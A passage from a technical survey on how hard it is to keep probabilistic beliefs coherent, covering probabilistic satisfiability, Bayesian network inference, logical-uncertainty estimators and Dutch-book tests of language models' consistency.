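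Their opening example, from Nils Nilsson, gives A a probability of 0.8, B 0.3, and "A implies B" 0.6. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so that case must have probability 0.4. Since A has probability 0.8, the case where both are true must also have probability 0.4. But B has only 0.3, so the three numbers are incoherent. Any value from 0.3 to 0.5 for "A implies B" would be coherent. A bookmaker can sell this reasoner $1 tickets on A and on "A implies B" for 80 and 60 cents, and buy a $1 ticket on B for 30 cents. The bookmaker collects a net $1.10 and pays out at most a net $1.

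With 300 sentences there may be far too many assignments to list, but if any prior fits the 300 probabilities, then some prior that gives weight to at most 301 assignments also fits them. The weights must satisfy 301 equations, one for each sentence and one that makes the total equal 1. As long as more than 301 assignments have weight, we can shift weight among them, while still satisfying every equation, until one weight reaches 0.

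Anyone who is shown the 301 assignments and their weights can quickly check the sums. This puts PSAT in NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The hard part is finding those 301 assignments among 2 × 10⁹⁰. If all the stated probabilities are 1, PSAT becomes the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is to determine whether any assignment makes every sentence true. A fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so PSAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as everything else in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none, but nobody has proved this.

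Probabilities can make an easy logical problem hard. When each sentence is an "or" of at most two propositions or their negations, SAT takes polynomial time, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that PSAT is still NP-complete. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the points of a graph can be colored with three colors so that linked points differ. For each point, they give the propositions "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue" a probability of 1/3 each. They give probability 1 to the sentences saying that no point has two colors and that no two linked points share one. In any coherent prior, every assignment with positive weight is then a correct coloring. Conversely, rotating the colors of one correct coloring gives two more, and giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 fits all the probabilities. So the probabilities are coherent exactly when the graph has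 a correct coloring.

To work out the largest possible payout, a bookmaker who has sold tickets on many sentences must find the assignment of truth values that makes the most valuable set of tickets win. This problem, called MAXSAT, is also NP-complete, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that a fast method for it would also solve PSAT. A Dutch book can therefore exist that no one can recognize in a reasonable time.

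Restricting the search to small solutions helps less in richer languages. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) considers formulas that can multiply probabilities, sum over the values of variables and describe the effects of interventions. Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is NEXP-complete even if only polynomially many assignments may have nonzero probability, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case.

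Typical PSAT problems can be much easier than the worst ones. In a later paper also called *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Finger and De Bona ran a solver on random problems with 150 propositions. They stated probabilities for twelve of the propositions and gave probability 1 to varying numbers of three-part "or" sentences. The slow problems clustered around 3.9 of these sentences per proposition, near the point where about half the problems have a solution. Away from that point, the solver could handle larger problems. It took 0.76 seconds to find a solution to a problem with 400 propositions and 50 stated probabilities, and 29.4 seconds to show that one with 200 propositions and 100 stated probabilities had no solution.

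*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) notes that this easy-hard-easy pattern has no theoretical explanation for NP-complete problems. The pattern occurs in random problems, and it may not hold for a reasoner's beliefs because they are not random.

### Updating in a Bayesian network

Bayesian networks need less storage and remove the need to check coherence. A network has a node for each proposition, and arrows lead to each node from its "parents", the propositions on which its probability directly depends. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of its parents' truth values. To find the probability of a complete truth assignment, we multiply one probability from each table. If each of the 300 propositions has at most three parents, each table has at most eight entries, so 2,400 numbers are enough to describe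 the whole prior. Any table entries between 0 and 1 produce a coherent prior when combined this way.

Updating is still expensive. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, summarizes the main results, starting with Gregory Cooper's proof in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in a network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. A course page from the University of Illinois has a small example of such a puzzle, which asks for truth values of W, X, Y and Z that satisfy three conditions:

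- X or Y or Z;
- X or not-Y or not-Z;
- X or W or Y.

We give each of the four letters a node with no parents and a probability of 1/2. Each condition gets a node that is true exactly when the condition holds, and a final node is true exactly when all three conditions hold. (For longer puzzles, a chain of nodes can combine the conditions two at a time, which keeps the tables small.) The probability that the final node is true is the share of the 16 truth assignments that solve the puzzle. All eight assignments with X true solve it, as do three of the eight with X false, so the probability is 11/16.

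A method that could quickly calculate this probability for any network would solve any puzzle of this kind, because the probability is above 0 exactly when a solution exists. It would also count the solutions. Such counting problems form a class called #P, which computer scientists believe is much harder than NP. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) describes the network problem as hard for #P.

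Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate answers are NP-hard too. This is easy to see if the approximation has to be right to within a constant factor, since the estimate must then be 0 when the probability is 0 and positive otherwise. A small absolute error is easier to achieve when no nodes have been observed. If we simulate the network 10,000 times, sampling each node after its parents, the share of runs in which the final node is true will typically be within half a percentage point of its probability.

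This shortcut fails once we have evidence. Suppose we learn that the final node is true and want the probability of X. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* states that finding even an estimate with an absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Always answering 1/2 is useless, but it guarantees an error of at most 0.5, and it is hard to guarantee anything better.

To see why, suppose we had a fast method with such a guarantee. If it puts X at 1/2 or more, the true probability cannot be 0, so some solution has X true. If it puts X below 1/2, the true probability cannot be 1, so some solution has X false. In the example, the true probability is 8/11, and an estimate of 0.3 would be within the allowed error. We would then set X to false, which still leaves three solutions. We fix X, ask about Y, and continue until every letter has a value. If the puzzle has a solution, we end up with one.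 If it has none, the method's answers are meaningless, and the final values fail when we check them.

Simulation fails here because we have to discard every run that contradicts the evidence. In the example we keep 11 of 16 runs. In a puzzle with 100 letters and one solution, we would need about 10³⁰ runs to get one usable run. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out the same weakness of naive sampling for probabilities near 0. Scott Aaronson's simulation of Bayesian agreement, discussed later, assumes that sampling is available.

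Randomized methods do not avoid the problem in general. According to Huggins, a fast randomized method that gave good estimates with high probability would imply fast randomized methods for every problem in NP. Using simpler formulas may not help either. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, shows that counting solutions is intractable even for some kinds of formula whose satisfiability can be checked in linear time, and that approximate counting is also intractable for most of the kinds he studied.

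### Restrictions that make updating fast

A network shaped like a chain is easy to update. If each of 300 propositions depends only on the one before it, we can calculate each probability in turn from the previous one, which takes a few hundred small sums. Treewidth measures how far a network is from this simple structure. A chain has treewidth 1, as does any tree in which each node has at most one parent. For a network of treewidth k, exact methods work through groups of up to k + 1 propositions and keep a table for each group. A table can have 2,048 entries when k is 10 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ when k is 50.

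Limiting treewidth therefore makes exact updating fast, but it rules out beliefs in which many propositions have tangled dependencies, as the conditions of a large logic puzzle usually do. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that the limit does not greatly reduce how well networks can describe real data sets. But finding the best network of limited treewidth is NP-hard if the limit is above 1.

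The other well-known restriction keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace the hardness of approximation to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. As Huggins explains, they also give a fast randomized method for networks without such extremes. For each proposition, we divide the highest probability that its table gives to "true" by the lowest, and do the same for "false". If a proposition is true with probability 0.9 or 0.3, depending on its parents, the ratios are 3 for "true" and 7 for "false". The method needs the largest ratio in the network to grow no faster than a polynomial in the network's size. It is better suited to rough answers, because its running time is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the work. *Inference for Probabilistic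 Dependency Graphs* (2023) notes that methods for limited treewidth can be polynomial in log(1/ε), so each further digit adds little work.

This restriction excludes exact logical relationships. A node for "A and B" has probability 1 when both parents are true and 0 otherwise, so one of its ratios is infinite. A network that meets the restriction therefore cannot represent the fact that "A and B" implies A, although it may be good enough for a doctor whose tests are never fully reliable.

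Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard, and that updating is tractable as long as the propositions are really random. That is true only if there is not too much evidence, because many weak observations can together amount to near certainty. Suppose a puzzle has 100 letters, and each condition has 100 unreliable witnesses, each of whom says "satisfied" with probability 0.9 if the condition holds and 0.1 if it does not. If they all say "satisfied", any assignment that breaks even one condition becomes at least 9¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, times less probable than one that solves the puzzle. There are only about 10³⁰ assignments, so if the puzzle has a solution, nearly all the probability goes to solutions. Estimating the probability of a letter is then as hard as before, although every number in the network lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

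*Probabilistic Inference* stresses that the hardness results concern the worst case, and that real problems often have structure that a program can exploit, such as two propositions that become independent once we know whether a third is true. The results therefore don't show that practical networks are usually hard, and there is no general theorem about which networks people will want to use.

### Learning from other people's opinions

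Updating can also be hard when the evidence is what other people think. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies a group of people who want to know whether a claim is true. Everyone starts with a probability of 1/2 and receives one private signal. The signals are independent given whether the claim is true. In each round, everyone announces whether they now think the claim is more likely true or false, and each person sees only certain neighbors' announcements. Everyone is honest and perfectly rational. This is common knowledge, as are the network and the reliability of each signal.

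The first rounds are easy to calculate. If each signal is right two times in three, a signal for "true" doubles the odds and a signal for "false" halves them. Someone who starts at even odds, receives a "true" signal and hears "true", "true" and "false" from three neighbors has odds of 2 × 2 × 2 × ½, or 4 to 1. But the neighbors' next announcements also reflect what they heard from their own neighbors, and these groups may overlap. To avoid counting the same signal twice, a Bayesian has to work out which combinations of private signals could have produced everything observed so far.

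Hązła and colleagues prove that calculating the correct announcement is already NP-hard after two rounds. They turn a logic puzzle with N true-or-false variables into a network in which some of the private signals represent truth values. The announcements an observer sees are consistent with one combination of signals for each truth assignment, plus an extra combination for each assignment that solves the puzzle. Each ordinary combination has a probability roughly proportional to 0.4ᵇ if the claim is true and 0.6ᵇ if it is false, where b is a number the network's designer can choose, such as 10N. Each extra combination has a probability roughly proportional to 0.9ᵇ if the claim is true and 0.6ᵇ if it is false.

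If the puzzle has no solution, the odds favor "false" by 1.5ᵇ to 1, or about 58ᴺ to 1. If it has even one solution, that solution's term of 0.9ᵇ is weighed against at most 2 × 2ᴺ terms of 0.6ᵇ. Since 58ᴺ is far greater than 2 × 2ᴺ, the observer should be almost certain that the claim is true. Approximating the probability is no easier than calculating it exactly, because the correct value is always extremely close to 0 or 1. An observer who takes a shortcut and gets the puzzle wrong will be confidently wrong about the claim.

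With more rounds, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, again even to approximate. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP. A typical PSPACE problem is to determine who can force a win in a game where two players take turns setting the letters of a puzzle, one trying to solve it and the other to spoil it. In the proof, each change of player adds another observer to the network, whose task includes working out what the previous observer concluded.

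These networks are artificial, and the theorem does not show that ordinary groups face such problems. The basic proof uses some almost perfectly reliable signals, but a variant needs no more than 50 fixed kinds of signal. Hązła and colleagues cite one case where everyone's calculations take polynomial time, in which the signals follow a normal distribution and people announce their exact beliefs. When people announce exact beliefs about a yes-or-no claim, Hązła and colleagues prove only that the exact calculation is #P-hard, and leave open whether approximation is hard.

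People in the original model eventually agree if the network connects everyone to everyone else in both directions, unless they become indifferent. The best known upper limit on the time this takes is n × 2ⁿ rounds for n people, or about 21 million rounds for 20 people. Hązła and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the calculations may help explain why honest people go on disagreeing even though, by Aumann's theorem, ideal Bayesians would not.

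### Solomonoff's universal prior

Everything so far assumes that someone has chosen the propositions and the prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a prior meant to make that choice unnecessary for anyone predicting a sequence of bits. It is defined using a computer that can run any program and is given one written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. A given program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations of the data get more weight than complicated ones.

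This prior covers every pattern that a program can describe, including random ones such as a coin with a 70% chance of heads. If a computable process generates the data, M's error at each step is the difference between its probability for the next bit and the true one. The expected sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most about 0.35K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true probabilities. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected number of predictions that are off by more than 10 percentage points is therefore at most about 35,000.

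However, M covers sequences rather than sentences. It predicts the next digit of pi well after seeing enough digits, but it gives no probability to a general law such as Goldbach's conjecture. We could list the truth values of all sentences of arithmetic as a sequence of bits, but no program generates that sequence, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

M is only limit computable. A program can run every input of up to k bits for k steps and add up the weights of those whose output begins with x. As k grows, the total rises toward M(x), but an input that has printed nothing yet may print x later.

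No computable method can match M's guarantee, by an argument that uses an adversary like the one that defeats calibration. The adversary always chooses a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 0.6, and a rough calculation is enough to find one. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method's predictions are off by at least 0.4 at every step, so the squared errors add up to infinity.

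We can make the prior computable by considering only programs of up to n bits and stopping each after t steps. A direct calculation takes about 2ⁿ⁺¹ × t steps for each prediction. With n = 100 and t = 1 million, that is 2.5 × 10³⁶ steps, or about 80 billion years for a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. The guarantee also then covers only patterns that some program can produce within those limits. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" in 2002 that has no fixed cutoff but gives less weight to slower programs. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter later analyzed a variant that learns any process whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. It is computable in doubly exponential time, but not in polynomial time.

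Much narrower mixtures can need little computation. Context-tree weighting, a data compression method from the 1990s, assumes that the probability of the next bit depends only on a few of the latest bits, and that the number of relevant bits may vary with their values. With a memory of up to five bits, there are 458,330 such models. The method calculates the weighted average of all their predictions exactly, and updates only six nodes of a tree for each new bit. It cannot learn the digits of pi, since no pattern in the last five bits predicts the next one.

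## Cheaper estimators and how to test them

Context-tree weighting takes little compute because it ignores almost every pattern. Other researchers have tried to give up less by looking for a program that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements within a fixed time, even if those probabilities are not fully coherent or do not cover every statement.

### The first digit of an enormous number

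*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers a tower of powers, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. A power 3ⁿ begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of n × log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301. As n increases, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1. The tower is a power of 3, so anyone who has to answer quickly should assign a probability of about 30.1% to its first digit being 1.

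The tower is the third number in a sequence that starts with 27 and 3²⁷ and then grows far faster. A program passes the Benford test if, as n grows, the probability it assigns to the nth number beginning with a 1 converges to log₁₀ 2, the frequency given by Benford's law. Earlier proposals had required only that the probability of each sentence converge as the computation continues, which does not constrain the probability assigned at any given time.

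A programmer can pass this test by building in the answer, so the paper generalizes it. An irreducible pattern with probability p is a set of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin to any program that runs within a time limit T. The standard axioms of set theory settle every sentence in the set, and a program can recognize the members within T. If a program of K bits that runs within T picks out sentences from the set, the share of true ones among the first m must stay within cK√(log log m)/√m of p, for some constant c. This margin shrinks to zero as m grows, so the share approaches p whenever the program picks out endlessly many sentences. Real coin tosses stay within a margin of this kind. To pass the general test, a system's probabilities must converge to p on every irreducible pattern.

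The paper's algorithm does this by comparing reference classes. To judge the Nth sentence, it tries the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It tests each candidate against every short program Y that picks out a set containing the sentence. For each Y, it looks for a program X that picks out another set containing the sentence. It then takes the sentences that belong to both sets and that it has time to settle, and calculates the share that are true. The penalty is the length of X or roughly √Q times the gap between that share and the candidate, whichever is larger, where Q is the number of settled sentences. A wrong candidate's penalty therefore keeps growing, while the right one's stays bounded. The algorithm chooses the candidate whose worst penalty is smallest.

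The running time is at most proportional to T × N⁴ × log T. For the 1,000th sentence, N⁴ alone is a trillion, so the algorithm may need over a trillion times as long as it takes to compute the patterns it can detect. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this is impractical and that they did not try to make the algorithm's estimates satisfy the laws of probability, even in the limit. Logical inductors, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and other co-authors introduced later in 2016, handle such patterns and also satisfy those laws in the limit.

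### The best estimate that polynomial time allows

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016) starts with a wager. A car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. The number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so its chance of being prime is about 24%, by the same reasoning as for the numbers near 10¹⁰⁰. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) Taking the bet is sensible at those odds, but the number equals 271 × 28099, so the bet loses.

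Checking more divisors would give a better estimate. Kosoy defines the best estimate that a limited reasoner could reach by such improvements. A problem consists of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over the questions that might come up. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

mean of (P − truth)² ≤ mean of (Q − truth)² + ε(k),

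where ε(k) shrinks toward 0 as k grows. In other words, no fast program has a noticeably better Brier score on large questions. Kosoy studies several versions, which differ in how fast ε must shrink and in whether programs can use random bits or hints.

For primes, the optimal estimator is correct, because polynomial-time tests for primality exist. In cryptography, by contrast, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), some questions are so hard that no fast program does noticeably better than a coin toss. An estimator that always answers 1/2 is optimal for those questions. But the same answer was worthless in the proof-search program, where better estimates took no more computing.

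Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Kosoy proves, under some technical conditions, that they are calibrated, that the estimates for two exclusive claims add up to an estimate for "one or the other", and that dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for A gives a conditional probability. These properties hold approximately, on average over the questions.

Any two optimal estimators also nearly agree. Suppose P₁ and P₂ are both optimal, and a third program outputs the average of their answers. For any question, the squared error of the average is the mean of the two squared errors minus (P₁ − P₂)²/4. If P₁ and P₂ differed much, the third program would score noticeably better than at least one of them, which is impossible because both are optimal. The mean of (P₁ − P₂)² is therefore at most 4ε(k). Two people who each run an optimal estimator for the same problem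 will agree closely on most large questions, even if they never communicate.

But an optimal estimator may not exist. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as whether the kth program on some list ever stops. At each size, either a program that always answers 1 or a program that always answers 0 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both, so it must be almost perfect at every large size. No program can be that accurate about whether other programs stop.

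Kosoy proves two positive results. The first is that every problem has an optimal estimator if programs may look up a short hint for each question size, since the hint can be the best short program for that size. Finding these hints may take a huge amount of computation or be impossible. The second result covers problems for which a program can generate questions with their answers. For example, we could multiply two large random primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in a 1. Nobody knows a fast way to tell from the product, but whoever picked the primes knows the answer. Kosoy's estimator generates many solved examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time, and applies the one with the lowest squared error to the new question. It needs no hints if the generator needs none.

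The theory does not cover every sentence. Kosoy doubts that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because nobody can say when a bet on it would be settled. An estimator's score is easy to measure, but it is usually very difficult to prove that no fast program can score better.

### Counting twin primes

Neither approach uses the kind of argument that persuades mathematicians of an unproved conjecture. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, want to turn such arguments into a formal method. They propose a "heuristic estimator", an efficient program that takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. A proof checker, by contrast, can only accept or reject a proof, so it can't assess a claim without one. If no argument on the list relates A to B, the estimator multiplies their probabilities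 to get the probability of "A and B". It revises this estimate when it is given an argument that they are related.

The main example is the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. By the prime number theorem, a randomly chosen number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. For N = 100 million, ln N is 18.42, which gives about 294,700 pairs.

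Further arguments change this figure. Primes are more common among smaller numbers, so adding up 1/(ln x)² for each x below N is more accurate. If the parities of x and x + 2 were independent, both numbers would be odd a quarter of the time. But they are always both odd or both even, so both are odd half the time, and the estimate doubles. Independence would also mean that neither number is divisible by 3 in 4/9 of cases. In fact this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which is 1/3 of cases, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. Every larger prime has a similar but smaller effect.

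| Arguments taken into account | Estimated pairs below 100 million |
|---|---|
| Independence, with the density of primes near 100 million | 294,700 |
| The higher density among smaller numbers | 333,500 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 667,100 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 500,300 |
| Divisibility by 5 and 7 | 456,000 |
| Divisibility by every larger prime | 440,400 |

The true number is 440,312, so the last estimate is off by about 0.01%. Accounting for divisibility by all the primes raises the estimate by about 32%. No proof rules out a further connection that would change the estimate completely, and no one even knows whether there are infinitely many pairs.

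The argument about divisibility by 2 is valid, yet it moved the estimate from 24% too low to 52% too high. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't require every argument to improve an estimate. They expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them, as Demski's troll did with theorems.

Presuming independence can also lead to certainty about something false. For pairs of primes that differ by 1, the first line of the table would again predict 294,700 pairs, and adding up the chances over all numbers would give probability 1 that there are infinitely many. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues note that these probabilities allow for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed. A reasoner who used them as betting odds would have no protection against confident error.

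They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- After seeing a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, it never puts X below 0, whatever other arguments it sees.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
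- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

The proof-search program and a similar "bad" estimator that Christiano and colleagues describe both fail the second. The "bad" estimator takes the midpoint of whatever bounds someone has proved.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, even for small logic circuits. One of their circuits has three input bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. Treating every gate as independent gives each of these two a 3/8 probability of being 1, and the output a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. But the two gates share an input, and the output is 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. The researchers also tried an estimator that tracks selected correlations between gates, but it often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

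A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it has seen imply that its estimates of a certain kind are 10% too low on average, it should already have raised them. (Logical inductors have a related property, since today's price approaches today's expectation of a later price.)

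In a more recent proposal, a language model would supply the arguments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would give a probability to any statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The system could answer at once, though its answers might then be incoherent. It could also average over explanatory statements proposed by a second component, such as a sketch of a proof for a conjecture. The paper sets out what the system should do but gives no algorithm for some parts, including the one that prepares its data.

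### Turning a Dutch book into a measurement

Existing language models can assign a probability to any sentence with a bounded amount of computation, so they have coverage and tractability. Their construction doesn't guarantee coherence, so we have to test for it. Checking coherence in full is NP-complete, but a tester can look for Dutch books that involve only a few sentences.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers bettors who can combine at most k propositions. For any fixed k, checking every combination takes polynomial time. With 300 propositions, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, each a tiny problem.

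A bettor who finds one Dutch book can make any amount of money by raising the stakes, so to compare systems we limit the combined face value of all tickets bought and sold to $1. Suppose a reasoner violates one of the following rules by d.

| Rule | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | d/2 |
| P(A) is the same however we word A | d/2 |
| P(A and B) is no more than P(A) | d/2 |
| P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | d/3 |
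| The probabilities of three exclusive claims that cover every case add up to 1 | d/3 |

To test conditional probabilities, we use a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true, pays nothing if only A is true, and returns its price if A is false. Suppose a model gives A 50%, B given A 80%, and "A and B" 30%, although the first two figures imply 40% for "A and B". At these prices, a bettor can buy a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if A and B are both true, sell the conditional ticket for 80 cents, and sell a ticket for 40 cents that pays 80 cents if A is true. If A and B are both true, the bettor gains 70 cents on the first ticket and loses 20 and 40 cents on the others. If only A is true, the bettor loses 30 cents on the first, gains 80 on the second and loses 40 on the third. If A is false, the bettor loses 30 cents on the first, breaks even on the second and gains 40 on the third. The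 profit is 10 cents in every case.

Searching for the best book across a whole set of claims is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies this method to forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0 (in units of the stock's usual daily variation), 38.33% to a return between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

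This figure also measures how far the model is from coherence. Raising the two low probabilities by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the high one by 1.1 makes all three consistent. In general, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest x such that changing each probability by at most x makes them all coherent. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, so the method works for unsettled questions. For arithmetic, though, the tester must know how the sentences are logically related, and can find only the violations that follow from those relations.

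### Testing language models

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the previous 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about the 14 combinations of ranges that were neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. The sample covered 100 pairs of stock and date from late 2025, and the study collected 365,100 answers, including those from its variations.

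The most coherent model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which lost an average of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. That loss is small, but 40 times what rounding could cause. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, which lost 19.9 cents. A program that answers 1/2 to all 14 questions loses 25 cents, since a bettor can sell it a quarter of a ticket on each of the four ranges for a total of 50 cents and pay out 25.

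Variations of the test on GPT-OSS-120B suggest where its incoherence comes from. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so randomness is not the main cause. Asking all 14 questions in one message reduced the profit nearly to zero. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%, raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or two days also increased incoherence, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

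Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested negation directly. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. They asked two systems whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. One was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the chance that its next word would be "yes" and from the figures it wrote when asked for a probability.

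| Result | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of P(A) + P(not-A) from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "Yes" to both A and not-A, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Here "yes" means a probability above 1/2. Jev's violations were about five times what the variation between identical requests could explain. It gave single labels an average probability of 38%, when the average must be one third. The two Qwen columns come from the same model and questions, asked in different ways, so a test of a language model measures the way of asking as well as the model.

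A model's answers can be less consistent across different forms of a question than across logically related claims. Dragonevskiy tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on facts, comparisons and invented stories. When all the questions had the same form, the median profit across the main logical patterns was at most 2.4 cents per dollar. He also compared the models' answers when the same claim was posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English. For the smallest model, the average profit was 15 cents, so its two answers differed by an average of 30 percentage points. For the largest, they differed by 13 points. Two honest people using the same copy of a model would therefore disagree because they had asked in different languages and forms.

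Dragonevskiy explains how training on text can cause this. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and style identifies the author 60% of the time. A perfect predictor of the text then gives the claim 60% in one style and 40% in the other. A bettor can sell it a ticket on the claim for 60 cents in the first style, buy the ticket back for 40 cents in the second, and keep 20 cents. Both figures are correct as probabilities that the asserting author is writing, but they are inconsistent as probabilities that the claim is true. More training on the same kind of text does not remove the difference.

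Sentences with "if" are harder to test. In formal logic, "A implies B" is true whenever A is false, but people rarely use "if" that way. A model that rejects both A and "if A then B" can seem reasonable in conversation, yet a bettor who uses the formal meaning can take 50 cents per dollar from it. Dragonevskiy found median profits of 34 to 50 cents on such questions but left them out of his main result because of this difference in meaning.

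### How a bad system can pass

A model can pass every test of a given size and fail a larger one. Suppose it gives 90% to each of the sentences "exactly one of A and B is true", "exactly one of B and C is true" and "exactly one of A and C is true", where A, B and C are any three claims. Any two of these sentences can be true together, so no bettor who uses only two can guarantee a profit. But all three can't be true at once, so a bettor can sell the model a ticket on each for a total of $2.70 and pay out at most $2.

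The same trick works with any odd number of claims arranged in a circle, where each sentence says that one claim differs in truth value from the next. All but one of these sentences can be true at once, so a model that gives 100% to every sentence in a circle of 101 passes any test that uses 100 or fewer of them. Betting against all 101 still yields a profit, but only about 1 cent per dollar.

A perfectly coherent system can be ignorant. On Andrews and Sarkar's questions, someone who knows nothing about stocks can give each of the four ranges 25% and add these to get the probabilities of combined ranges. No bettor can make a guaranteed profit from these forecasts. Their Brier score is 0.214 whatever the stock does, while the 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but the guaranteed profit a bettor could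 make varied across models by a factor of about 100, and the Brier scores by only about 10%.

Coherent beliefs can also be confidently wrong, as with the prior that gives "PA is inconsistent" probability 1. Dragonevskiy found a milder version of this problem in his own results. The 7-billion-parameter model had a median profit of almost zero on questions of the same form, but it was also nearly certain of most of its answers, including many about invented stories that gave it no reason to be certain. He concluded that some of the model's apparent coherence was only confidence.

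Training a model to pass makes this problem worse unless something else rewards accuracy. Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on true-or-false facts while penalizing it for any profit a bettor could make from negations or from changes in the form of the question. The median profit on negations fell from 24 cents to 0.3 cents, but in about half of the training runs the model either gave 50% to everything or gave extreme, mutually consistent probabilities that had little to do with the truth. He then added a Brier penalty for inaccuracy on questions with known answers. In ten new runs, the median profit fell to 0.15 cents, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without the bettor.

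These results come from a single author, have had no outside peer review, and did not fully carry over to the larger model. With the same settings, one of four runs at 7 billion parameters ended with 51% accuracy on the facts, about the same as guessing, even though a bettor could make almost nothing by exploiting inconsistencies between its probabilities for statements and their negations.

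## Getting two ideal Bayesians to agree

The agreement requirement concerns two reasoners who know different things. Aumann's theorem guarantees that two ideal Bayesians, who have unlimited computing power, will agree if they share a prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge.

### States, partitions and common knowledge

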